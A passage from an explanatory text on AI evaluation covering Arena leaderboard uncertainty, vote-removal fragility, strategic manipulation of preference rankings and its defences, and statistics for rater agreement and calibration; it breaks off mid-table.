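The intervals in the table show how far off each score might be because of chance in which votes were cast. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboard, calculates 95% intervals, which means that intervals calculated this way should contain the true score 95% of the time. More votes make an interval narrower. Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), with fewer than 3,000 votes, has a margin of 11 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 (High), with over 72,000, has a margin of 4.

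Until July 2025, Arena calculated these margins by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the votes and recalculating the scores for each. It then switched to a formula that gives almost the same answer much faster. At the same time, it improved the weighting of models that had appeared less often. The new weighting widened the margins and produced more ties.

Arena now gives every model a "raw rank", its position by score, and a "rank spread", the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval is above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

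In the September table, Claude Fable 5's interval goes down to 1502, and five other models have intervals that reach above that. Among these ten models, its rank spread is 1 to 6. Muse Spark 1.1 can rank no higher than fourth, because three models' intervals are entirely above its own. Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) could rank anywhere from first to tenth.

Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The first and tenth models are tied by this rule, since both could be fourth. But their score intervals do not overlap, so the votes show that the first is stronger. Scores are a better guide than rank spreads for comparing two particular models. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For first and tenth place this is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and the lead of 15 points is well outside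 it. For first and second place the margin is √(5² + 4²), or about 6 points, and the lead of 2 points is within it.

On a leaderboard of 300 models, each with a 95% interval, about 15 intervals will miss the true score. *Chatbot Arena* therefore also gives wider intervals, which are meant to hold for all the models at once. Neither kind accounts for unrepresentative visitors or dishonest votes, so a score can be misleading even when its interval is very narrow.

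### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues, based mainly at MIT, examined how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader, if they could choose which ones. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of the leader, GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. Removing three was enough to change which models were in the top five.

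The researchers used a first-order approximation to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, because checking every pair of votes would have meant refitting the scores about 1.65 billion times. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores exactly. The check starts with the pairs of models whose scores are closest and takes less than three minutes on a laptop. The final recalculation confirms every ranking change the check reports, but the check can miss some, so the minimum number of votes needed to change the ranking may occasionally be smaller than reported.

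In the two deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets affect a Bradley-Terry score most because each vote moves the score in proportion to how improbable the result was. But two votes among thousands can move a score by only a fraction of a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have had nearly identical scores.

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other sets of comparisons.

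| Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, machine grader | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, machine grader | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The basketball result shows that this fragility isn't peculiar to language models or to careless voters. A close contest at the top is enough.

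The MT-bench ranking was far steadier. MT-bench has 80 multi-turn questions that its makers wrote to separate models on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions and the expert raters explain the difference. The questions probably matter more, because the ranking was also fairly steady when a machine grader replaced the experts. MT-bench also had only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would make any ranking harder to overturn. The study found that rankings were more sensitive when scores were close, so its results don't show how much of the steadiness is due to the experts.

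### What worst-case removal says about ordinary error

The finding describes the effect of removing the two most damaging votes, chosen by someone with all the data. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The finding also doesn't mean that 0.003% of Arena's votes are wrong.

More votes reduce ordinary sampling error, but they don't protect a small lead against worst-case removal of a fixed share of the votes. Suppose that A beats B in 5,100 of 10,000 comparisons. A's win rate is 51%, with a margin of error of just under one percentage point, so its lead is barely outside the range of chance. Removing 201 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, would put B ahead. If A instead wins 510,000 of 1,000,000 comparisons, the margin of error falls to about a tenth of a point, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the lead. Removing about 2% of the votes, all of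 them A's wins, would still reverse it, because A's win rate is still only 51%.

A ranking can therefore pass the usual statistical test and still be fragile. Huang and colleagues found cases in which one model was the sole leader even after allowing for confidence intervals, but lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes. This matters if some votes are careless or dishonest, because such votes are not a random sample of all the votes. If all the votes are honest and representative, the confidence interval is the better measure of the ranking's uncertainty.

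To make rankings firmer, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are and using prompts that better separate the models. Arena's Expert leaderboard does something like the second, using only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. Arena reports that the models are further apart on this leaderboard, though far fewer votes count towards it.

### Why other models' results change a model's rank

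A Bradley-Terry ranking is closely related to a Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. A Borda count therefore orders candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives the same order, provided that every pair is equally likely to come up and there are enough votes. The paper studied the reward models used in training, but leaderboards use the same calculation.

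Ranking models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, because at the best fit each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A model with a higher strength has a higher predicted win rate against the field, so it must also have a higher actual one.

Consider three models with these results:

- B beats A in 52% of their comparisons;
- A beats C in 80%;
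- B beats C in 70%.

With only A and B on the leaderboard, B is first. When C joins, A takes the lead because its average win rate is (48 + 80)/2 = 64%, while B's is (52 + 70)/2 = 61%. Voters still prefer B to A, but A beats C more often than B does.

Votes that don't involve A can reverse the order again. If B's win rate against C rises from 70% to 78%, B's average becomes 65% and B moves back into first place.

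The mix of prompts has a similar effect. Suppose B beats A 55% of the time on letters and 40% on computer code. If 80% of prompts are letters and the rest are code, B wins 52% overall. If the split is even, B wins only 47.5%, although voters' preferences on each type of prompt are the same. Arena's mix changed in May 2026 when it added the votes from interrupted chats, which involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena warned that this might shift scores slightly.

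Arena's ranking only approximately matches a Borda count. Its weighting is meant to treat all pairs equally, as the theorem requires, but Arena also adjusts for biases such as the preference for the left-hand answer and, on some leaderboards, for style.

Fleisig and colleagues measured how a model's rank depends on which other models are included, using a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and recalculated the order of the rest. Some models moved by as many as four places. Part of this movement came from having fewer votes, because removing the same number of votes at random also changed the order. When they removed the ChatGPT, LLaMA or Command R family, however, some other models gained more than random removal could explain, which can happen without anyone cheating.

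### Deliberate manipulation

Political scientists have long known that people can exploit a Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence the result have a reason to misreport their preferences. Fleisig and colleagues tested three strategies on the same 55 models by altering the historical data, without changing the live site.

In strategic voting, people vote for whichever answer helps a favoured model, even when both answers come from its rivals. In strategic prompting, they vote honestly but keep asking the kinds of questions that the favoured model handles well. In strategic nomination, someone enters extra copies of a competitor that the favoured model beats more easily than its rivals do.

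| Strategy | Most that the researchers added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | 10 copies of a model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | both of the above | 45 places |

These are the largest gains for any model. Nomination usually raised a model by one to seven places. The 45-place jump was exceptional, since the combined strategy raised only nine of the 55 models by more than ten places. Voting alone raised 23 models by more than ten places.

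Models were easiest to move up the ranking when many others had slightly higher scores, because a few extra points then carried them past several rivals. Scores on Arena's current text leaderboard are crowded in this way. But models already in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down, partly because they had more votes.

The dataset is small, which limits what these results show about Arena today. The researchers found that the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes in their data, or about 2,000. The same share of five million votes is 100,000, which would be much harder to supply unnoticed. Leaderboards for specialised tasks such as coding and search have far fewer votes, so they are easier to manipulate. The main results for strategic voting also assume that the manipulator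 can tell which models are answering. In separate tests, the researchers could often, but not always, do this.

Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and colleagues (2025) in which adding a few hundred dishonest votes to 1.7 million changed the top rankings. This is compatible with the larger figures, since overtaking a nearly equal rival takes far fewer votes than climbing 15 places.

A developer might also gain by entering several copies of its model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that this can work even if every voter is honest and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Each copy receives its own votes, so each has a separate chance of a lucky score, and the developer benefits from the luckiest. The advantage comes from noise and would disappear with unlimited votes. It is greatest when the leading models are close. In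 March 2026, the first model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to find and remove suspicious votes. *Chatbot Arena* describes a test that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags people whose choices are too unusual. The researchers tried it on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. It missed many because they behaved normally some of the time, and a careful manipulator could do the same.

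Fleisig and colleagues suggest that sites should also require verified accounts and look for people whose votes consistently help one model. Sites could limit how many comparisons a user can view without voting, since a manipulator could otherwise wait for the useful ones. None of these measures would easily catch a large group in which each person casts only a few dishonest votes.

Strategic prompting is harder to police because every vote may be sincere. Organisers can sort prompts into groups, by language for example, and give each group a fixed weight, so that many extra questions in one group can't change the overall result. They then have to decide how much each group should count. Giving Hungarian the same weight as English would prevent one kind of manipulation but make the ranking less representative of what most visitors ask.

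A site can counter strategic nomination by refusing to list many similar models at once or by changing how it adds up the votes. Two Pacific island states, Kiribati and Nauru, have used different counting methods. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and political scientists have documented strategic voting and nomination there. Nauru gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The same tactics seem to be much less effective in Nauru, because extra candidates near the bottom of a ballot make little difference.

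Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's rule to the Bradley-Terry calculation by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The change also alters the ranking when nobody is manipulating it.

Hays and colleagues propose a defence against copies that asks developers to rank their own models before seeing the vote results. If the votes put a developer's models in a different order, every model in the disputed group receives the group's lowest score. A lucky copy then gains almost nothing, because its score falls to that of the less lucky copy. Developers usually know which of their models is best, so their rankings can also correct some of the noise in the votes. In simulations based on Arena data, the method made the overall ranking more accurate even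 when developers put some of their own models in the wrong order.

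## What agreement between raters does and does not show

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so two of them rarely judge the same pair of answers. When experts grade a benchmark, several of them usually judge the same piece of work, and the organisers report how often their verdicts match. High agreement can result from careful grading, but also from raters sharing a bias or giving nearly every piece of work the same verdict.

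### Raw agreement, luck and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. With three raters, researchers usually average it over the three pairs.

Some agreement would occur even if the raters never looked at the work. Suppose that two raters each pass 70% of it at random. Both will pass the same piece 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both will fail it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they will agree in 58% of cases. This is chance agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

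kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these raters actually agreed 79% of the time, kappa would be (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can rank the same results differently. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, pairs of raters classified published papers. They agreed 92.4% of the time on whether a paper met a strict criterion (kappa 0.642) and 89.8% of the time on what kind of outcome it measured (kappa 0.867). The agreement on outcomes is the better result, because chance alone would have produced only about 23% agreement there, compared with about 79% on the criterion.

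Kappa suits two raters who sort work into categories. Researchers use related statistics for other cases.

| Statistic | Kind of verdict | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, such as pass or fail | Two |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades, with part credit for near misses | Two |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Three or more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, grades or numbers | Any number, even if some verdicts are missing |
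| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers choose how much each kind of disagreement counts, so ratings of 4 and 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work, rather than differences between raters scoring the same piece. Some versions exclude consistent differences in strictness, such as one rater always scoring ten points lower than the others, while other versions count them as disagreement. If all the work is of similar quality, the ICC will be low even when raters differ by only a point or two.

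The choice of statistic often matters less than the size of the sample. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, two raters agreed on 18 of 23 pairs. Kappa (0.658) and alpha (0.663) were nearly the same, but with only 23 pairs, the true rate of raw agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

### 94.4% agreement when almost everything fails

Mazeika and colleagues report that the Remote Labor Index's raters agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had completed a project, and they call this high reliability. The best agent had completed only 2.5% of its projects. As an illustration, suppose that each rater passed 2.5% of the work at random. Two raters would then agree

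0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1%

of the time, slightly more often than the real raters did.

This doesn't mean that the real raters did worse than chance, because the 2.5% is the pass rate after a majority vote among three raters. The pass rate for individual verdicts is unknown, but it must have been higher. Each disagreement consists of one pass and one fail, so if 5.6% of pairs disagreed, at least 2.8% of all verdicts were passes. If the individual rate was 4%, chance would produce 92.3% agreement and kappa would be 0.27. At that rate, when one rater passed a piece of work, another would have passed it about 30% of the time.

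Agreement that weak would not undermine the main finding, because raters still failed nearly all the work and a single vote to pass is outvoted by the majority. But the 94.4% is poor evidence that raters could agree on which work was acceptable, since they saw so little acceptable work.

The same raw figure would mean much more at today's success rates.

| Share of verdicts that are passes | Agreement expected by luck | Kappa if raw agreement is 94.4% |
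|---|---|---|
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 |
| 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.79 |
| 41.3% | 51.5% | 0.88 |

The last two rows use the best automation rates of July and November 2026, on the assumption that individual raters passed work at the same rate as the majority.

However, raw agreement has probably not stayed at 94.4%. Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as agents' work became more complex. If kappa had stayed at 0.27, raw agreement at a 41.3% success rate would be only about 65%. In July 2026, Scale Labs still quoted the original 94.4% beside a leaderboard whose top score was 15.8%, and the Center for AI Safety gave no new figure in its update that month. A new figure would be more informative than the original because raters now see plenty of work that might pass.

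### A similar figure that means more

MKA, a Google DeepMind benchmark, tests agents on professional work with visual material such as blueprints and medical scans. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, had three experts and a machine grader mark 50 pieces of work against detailed rubrics. The experts and the machine agreed on 96.2% of the criteria, barely more than the Remote Labor Index's 94.4%. But both passed about 70% of the criteria, so luck would have produced only 57.6% agreement:

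kappa = (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.91.

The high kappa is partly due to how the researchers chose the criteria. They kept only the more important ones and removed some that the work easily passed, to balance passes and fails in the sample. If 95% of the verdicts had been passes, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Balancing the sample is sensible because it tests graders on cases where they could plausibly differ, but the resulting kappa may not apply to the whole benchmark.

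The experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of the criteria. Singh and colleagues expected this because the rubrics specify facts that a rater can check, such as a calculated value or a required field.

### Where kappa misleads

Kappa can also be misleading when one verdict is rare. In *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, two people checked 30 statements and disagreed about one. Kappa was 0 because one rater passed all 30 statements and the other passed 29, so they would also be expected to agree on 29 by chance.

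The researchers therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, a statistic that assumes little agreement by chance when nearly all verdicts are the same. For these 30 statements, AC1 is about 0.97. For the Remote Labor Index, with a 4% pass rate, it would be 0.94 instead of 0.27.

AC1 gives raters credit for agreeing on the common verdict, whereas kappa depends mostly on whether they pick out the same rare cases. The automation rate counts those rare cases, so kappa is more useful to people reading that rate. Organisers could avoid the argument over which statistic to use by publishing how often both raters passed the work, both failed it, or disagreed, so that anyone could calculate either one.

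### Agreement on comparisons

Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% agreement between the professionals who graded GDPval. This figure counts a pair of verdicts as half in agreement if one grader declares a tie and the other prefers one of the deliverables, so the share of identical verdicts may be lower. If a tenth of the pairs were of this kind, that share would be 65.8%.

Alpha and weighted kappa can both handle ordered verdicts such as GDPval's (loss, tie, win), although the researchers considered kappa and alpha less suitable because of that order. For a rough correction, suppose a model loses 60% of its comparisons, ties 10% and wins 30%. Chance agreement under the half-credit rule would then be 55%, and the corrected figure would be (0.708 − 0.55) / 0.45 = 0.35.

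The Remote Labor Index has comparisons too, in which raters judge two agents' deliverables against each other. Its raters agreed on 56.9% of these, compared with 33.0% if they had picked at random among the three possible answers. That gives a corrected figure of 0.36, about the same as GDPval's. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one rater saw a difference and the other did not. Under GDPval's half-credit rule, the same verdicts would score

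56.9% + 37.2%/2 = 75.5%,

which is higher than GDPval's 70.8%. The published figures make GDPval's graders look far more consistent mainly because the two benchmarks count ties differently.

Agreement also depends on how close the competitors are. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As models improve, graders may disagree more often even if they are just as careful.

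### How averaging raises reliability

An average of several raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's score, because personal errors partly cancel out. Suppose that two raters' scores have a correlation of *r*. On a simple model, a share *r* of the variation in each rater's scores is common to all the raters, and the remaining 1 − *r* is personal error. Averaging *k* raters keeps the common part and divides the variance of the errors by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

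*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores correlated at 0.967 on average, which is remarkably high for a 100-point scale, so one rater would have ordered the answers almost the same way as all nine. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.996 for the nine raters' average score, and Tiwari reports the same figure as an intraclass correlation (ICC).

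Averaging matters more when raters disagree. If their scores correlate at 0.45, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.71, rising to 0.88 with nine raters and 0.90 with eleven.

An ICC for an average can therefore be high even when individual raters agree weakly. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), three raters scored 20 outputs of AI research systems on how closely they matched a human researcher's work. The reported ICC of 0.72 is for the average of all three raters, which implies an ICC of about 0.46 for a single rater. A team that used the same method with only one rater would get much noisier scores.

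A majority vote has a similar effect on pass-or-fail verdicts. If each rater independently makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

### Errors and differences of taste

Averaging removes errors, but raters can disagree without anyone making an error. In the earlier example, model Y wrote a note telling tenants that their water would be off, but left out what time it would come back. A rater who passes the note because they didn't notice the omission has made an error, and would probably change their verdict if someone pointed it out.

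Now suppose two notes contain all the facts, but one is brief and the other is longer and apologises. One landlord may prefer the brief note and another the apology, and both may be right about what suits their tenants. If half the raters always choose the brief note and half always choose the longer one, two raters picked at random will agree half the time and kappa will be zero, even though each rater is consistent.

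More raters would measure that even split more precisely, but they wouldn't show that one note is better. Reporting the two groups separately would be more useful. Evaluators can check whether such groups exist by giving raters the same work twice, because careless errors will often change the second time, while a settled preference should stay the same.

Professional standards can differ as much as tastes. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark based on business cases, experts independently wrote their own rubrics, which averaged 10.7 criteria. Two experts' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time. In one case, raters with different rubrics gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Some rubrics may have been poor, but raters could also have reached very different scores by applying their own rubrics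 correctly.

If these experts had all used one rubric, they would probably have agreed much more often. Their standards would still differ, but whoever wrote the rubric would have chosen which to apply. Similarly, the near-perfect agreement on MKA shows that experts can apply the criteria consistently, but it does not show whether another expert would have chosen the same criteria.

### Agreement from a shared bias

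Raters who share a bias agree more often because of it. Suppose that answers differ in quality and length, that the two are unrelated, and that every rater likes long answers. Length accounts for twice as much of the variance in their scores as quality does, and each rater's personal errors account for as much as quality. Two raters' scores will then correlate at

(1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75.

If the raters stopped caring about length, the correlation between their scores would fall to 0.50, but the average score of nine raters would correlate with true quality at 0.95, compared with 0.57 when they all favoured length. Agreement measures reliability, and in this case the less reliable raters produce more valid scores.

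Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar pattern among machine graders. Three people and five machine graders scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the machines agreed with one another about as much as the people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but a machine's scores correlated with a person's at only 0.207. This suggests that the machines shared a standard that people did not.

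The gap was smaller when the answers had to meet requirements that a rater could check. For those answers, the correlation between machine and human ratings was 0.418, close to the 0.474 between human raters.

Averaging the machines' ratings did not remove the standard they shared. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the machines with the average score of two people. On acceptable language, the average of five machines correlated with that score at about 0.38, and the researchers' projection for an unlimited number of similar machines is about 0.40. A third person judging alone reached 0.43, and an average of five people would reach about 0.62 if people's errors are independent.

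A single grader can also be consistent without being right. Tiwari had two small machine graders score every answer three times. One, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with the human raters' scores at only 0.275.

Both studies use human judgment as the standard, but people can share a bias too. The judges in the 1956 translation experiment probably did when they rewarded good grammar.

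Efforts to increase agreement can make this problem worse. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a paper on software for drafting special-education plans, cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues on guidelines that researchers tailor to make their raters agree. Such guidelines can raise agreement within a research group while its verdicts diverge from those of other groups.

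## How raters are calibrated

Rater calibration means getting raters to apply the same standard, either by training them or by correcting their verdicts statistically. Raters who agree are not necessarily calibrated, because they may share a bias. Organisers therefore need a reference from outside the group, usually answers that experts have settled beforehand, and the calibration can be no better than that reference.

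"Calibrated" has a separate meaning for probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where they turn a machine grader's judgements into the probability that a person would find a document useful. They compared these probabilities with 7,080 human grades and found an average gap of 5.4 percentage points. A rater who clicks "pass" or "fail" states no probability, so this kind of calibration doesn't apply to ordinary verdicts.

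### Choosing raters

Organisers first decide who may rate. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues interviewed, trained and quizzed candidates, and also looked for a history of promotion and management responsibility. People who pass such filters know the job, but they may still rank the same work differently.

Projects that recruit online use simpler filters. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. To check the machine grader, the researchers hired raters through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Raters had to live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, speak English as a first language and have a degree. They also needed at least 100 earlier submissions and an approval rate of 95%. A good approval rate suggests that someone follows instructions, but it is weak evidence of good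 judgement.

A qualifying test is more direct, but a short one lets many weak raters through. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, a rater who judges 90% of such items correctly will pass 93% of the time, but one who judges 70% correctly will still pass 38% of the time. With 50 items and a pass mark of 40, the weaker rater's chance of passing falls to about 8%, while the stronger one almost always passes.

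### Guidelines and practice

Written guidelines explain what each verdict means, ideally with worked examples. In 2020, OpenAI asked trained raters to score news summaries from 1 to 7. Under the instructions, reprinted in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026), a summary that mentioned anything absent from the article, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. Without that rule, sensible raters might disagree about whether to forgive a harmless addition. For coherence, the instructions described only scores of 1, 4 and 7, so each rater had to decide what separated a 5 from a 6.

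Translation researchers often ask raters to mark errors instead of giving an overall impression. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a rater names each error's type and grades its severity, and a formula converts these annotations into a score. A common version assigns 5 penalty points to a major error and 1 to a minor one, so a passage with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7. Raters no longer have to agree on what "70 out of 100" means, but they do have to agree on what counts as "major", because upgrading one of the minor errors would raise the penalty from 7 to 11. WMT's method, error span annotation, keeps the severities but asks raters for their own overall score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares people with language models on both schemes.

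Raters can still read the same guidelines differently, so organisers have them practise on items with agreed answers. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a benchmark of mental-health support. Three clinical experts wrote the criteria and agreed on the reference answers. Seven graduate students with clinical training then marked practice conversations independently, discussed their disagreements at a workshop and marked more conversations. The researchers dropped one student whose work did not meet their quality criteria. Because the students had not written the marking criteria, the exercise also tested whether those criteria were clear enough for others to use.

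The reference answers need checking too. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-examined 108 error markings that human raters had made in texts generated from data, and judged only 45.3% of them correct. New raters trained to reproduce such markings would learn the earlier raters' mistakes.

### Checks during the work

Once the actual rating begins, organisers can hide items with known answers among the others. Schmidt and colleagues sometimes added an off-topic document to the search results their raters were grading. If a rater gave it a score above zero, the researchers discarded that rater's whole review of the query.

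*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on labelling quotations, mixed two check questions into each rater's 20 items. For one of its two collections of quotations, it used check questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier raters had agreed. Near-unanimous questions make fair checks because a wrong answer is hard to defend. But they are also easy, so they catch careless raters and miss careful ones who apply a different standard to hard cases. With only two check questions, someone guessing at random would pass both a quarter of the time if each had two possible answers.

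When raters disagree, organisers can take a majority vote, ask another rater or have the raters discuss the case. They should keep the original verdicts, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how well the guidelines worked. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tests another remedy, in which a rater reviews and edits existing error marks. This improved the marks, mostly by marking errors that the first pass had missed. At least in translation, many disagreements probably come from oversights rather than different standards.

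A rater's standard can also drift. Someone who has just read a hundred poor answers may begin to pass mediocre ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends monitoring raters' severity over time. One way to do this is to give raters comparable items each week whose correct ratings are already settled. If a rater passes 60% of them in the first week and 75% in the fourth, the rater has probably become more lenient, provided there are enough items to rule out chance.

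### Deciding whose verdicts count

Organisers who see the results before deciding which raters to exclude can, even unintentionally, choose the rule that gives the answer they hoped for. Harfi and colleagues avoided this by fixing their statistics and exclusion rules before collecting any data. But one of their rules was circular, because they were testing whether their machine grader agreed with people and the rule excluded anyone whose agreement with the machine was little better than chance. It removed one rater and raised agreement between individual verdicts and the machine only from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.50. With a worse machine grader, the same rule could have hidden the grader's poor performance by excluding the raters who disagreed with it.

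Schmidt and colleagues used a safer rule when they compared two metrics for search results. A separate team managed the raters and could exclude someone only for reasons unrelated to either metric, such as failing the hidden checks or disagreeing with other raters. The team excluded one rater, and including that rater's reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

Excluding raters sometimes matters much more. In another experiment, Harfi and colleagues asked eight people to compare a model's ordinary replies with replies it wrote after seeing the rubric. The raters preferred the rubric-guided replies in 80% of the 144 comparisons that were not ties. One rater, who spent a median of 20 seconds on each pair when the researchers had set a minimum of 60, preferred the rubric-guided reply 20% of the time. Without that rater, the overall figure is about 90%. Harfi and colleagues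 kept all eight raters in their main result, as they had planned.

### Correcting for each rater's errors

Training leaves some differences between raters, and statistical models can correct for part of them. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, assumes that each item has one true class, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and that each rater has a personal rate of every kind of mistake. Given the raters' verdicts y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability that the true class is c is proportional to

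π(c) × C₁(c, y₁) × C₂(c, y₂) × …

Here π(c) is the share of items in class c, and Cᵢ(c, k) is the probability that rater i gives verdict k when the true class is c. A rater's confusion matrix is the table of these probabilities for that rater.

Suppose half of all outputs are acceptable. Rater A judges 90% of both kinds correctly. Raters B and C are lax, passing 80% of acceptable outputs but also 70% of unacceptable ones. If A fails an output while B and C pass it, the two possibilities have these weights:

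- acceptable: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032;
- unacceptable: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.2205.

The probability that the output is acceptable is 0.032 / 0.2525, or 13%. A majority vote would have passed it.

In practice nobody knows the error rates or the true classes beforehand. A method called expectation-maximisation estimates both. It starts with a guess at the classes, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates each rater's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

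A set of trusted answers gives the estimates a better starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses 400 human-labelled items to start the estimates for two machine classifiers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of sound and video, applies the model to human raters and starts from items that five people had labelled independently. It also sets up the model as if each in-house expert already had a long record of correct answers. The data may not be enough to overturn this assumption.

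The Dawid-Skene model has no term for item difficulty. A rater may be right 99% of the time on easy items and 60% on hard ones, but the model uses the same error rate for both. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how hard an item is, how well it separates good raters from bad, and how easily someone could guess the answer.

The model also suits scales with few grades better, because with K possible grades it must estimate K(K − 1) probabilities for each rater. That is two for pass or fail, but 42 for a seven-point scale. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining machine graders, points out that the model is wrong in principle when quality varies continuously, because it sorts all items into a few classes.

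A more serious problem is that the model assumes raters make their errors independently. If most of them favour long answers, it will treat their shared preference as the truth and classify the few who ignore length as unreliable.

### Separating quality from severity

Some raters are simply stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives each rater a severity and estimates it together with the quality of the work. For output n, criterion i and rater j, it predicts the odds of receiving grade k rather than the grade below:

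ln [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ.

The output's quality is θₙ, the criterion's difficulty is δᵢ, and the rater's severity is ρⱼ. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to move up to grade k. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater a separate set of thresholds, which can also reveal raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

For a single pass-or-fail criterion, the formula reduces to

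P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(ρ − θ)).

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the rater's severity in place of the opponent's strength.

Suppose models X and Y each produce 100 outputs. A harsh rater scores 80 of X's and 20 of Y's, and a lenient rater scores the rest.

| | Harsh rater passes | Lenient rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
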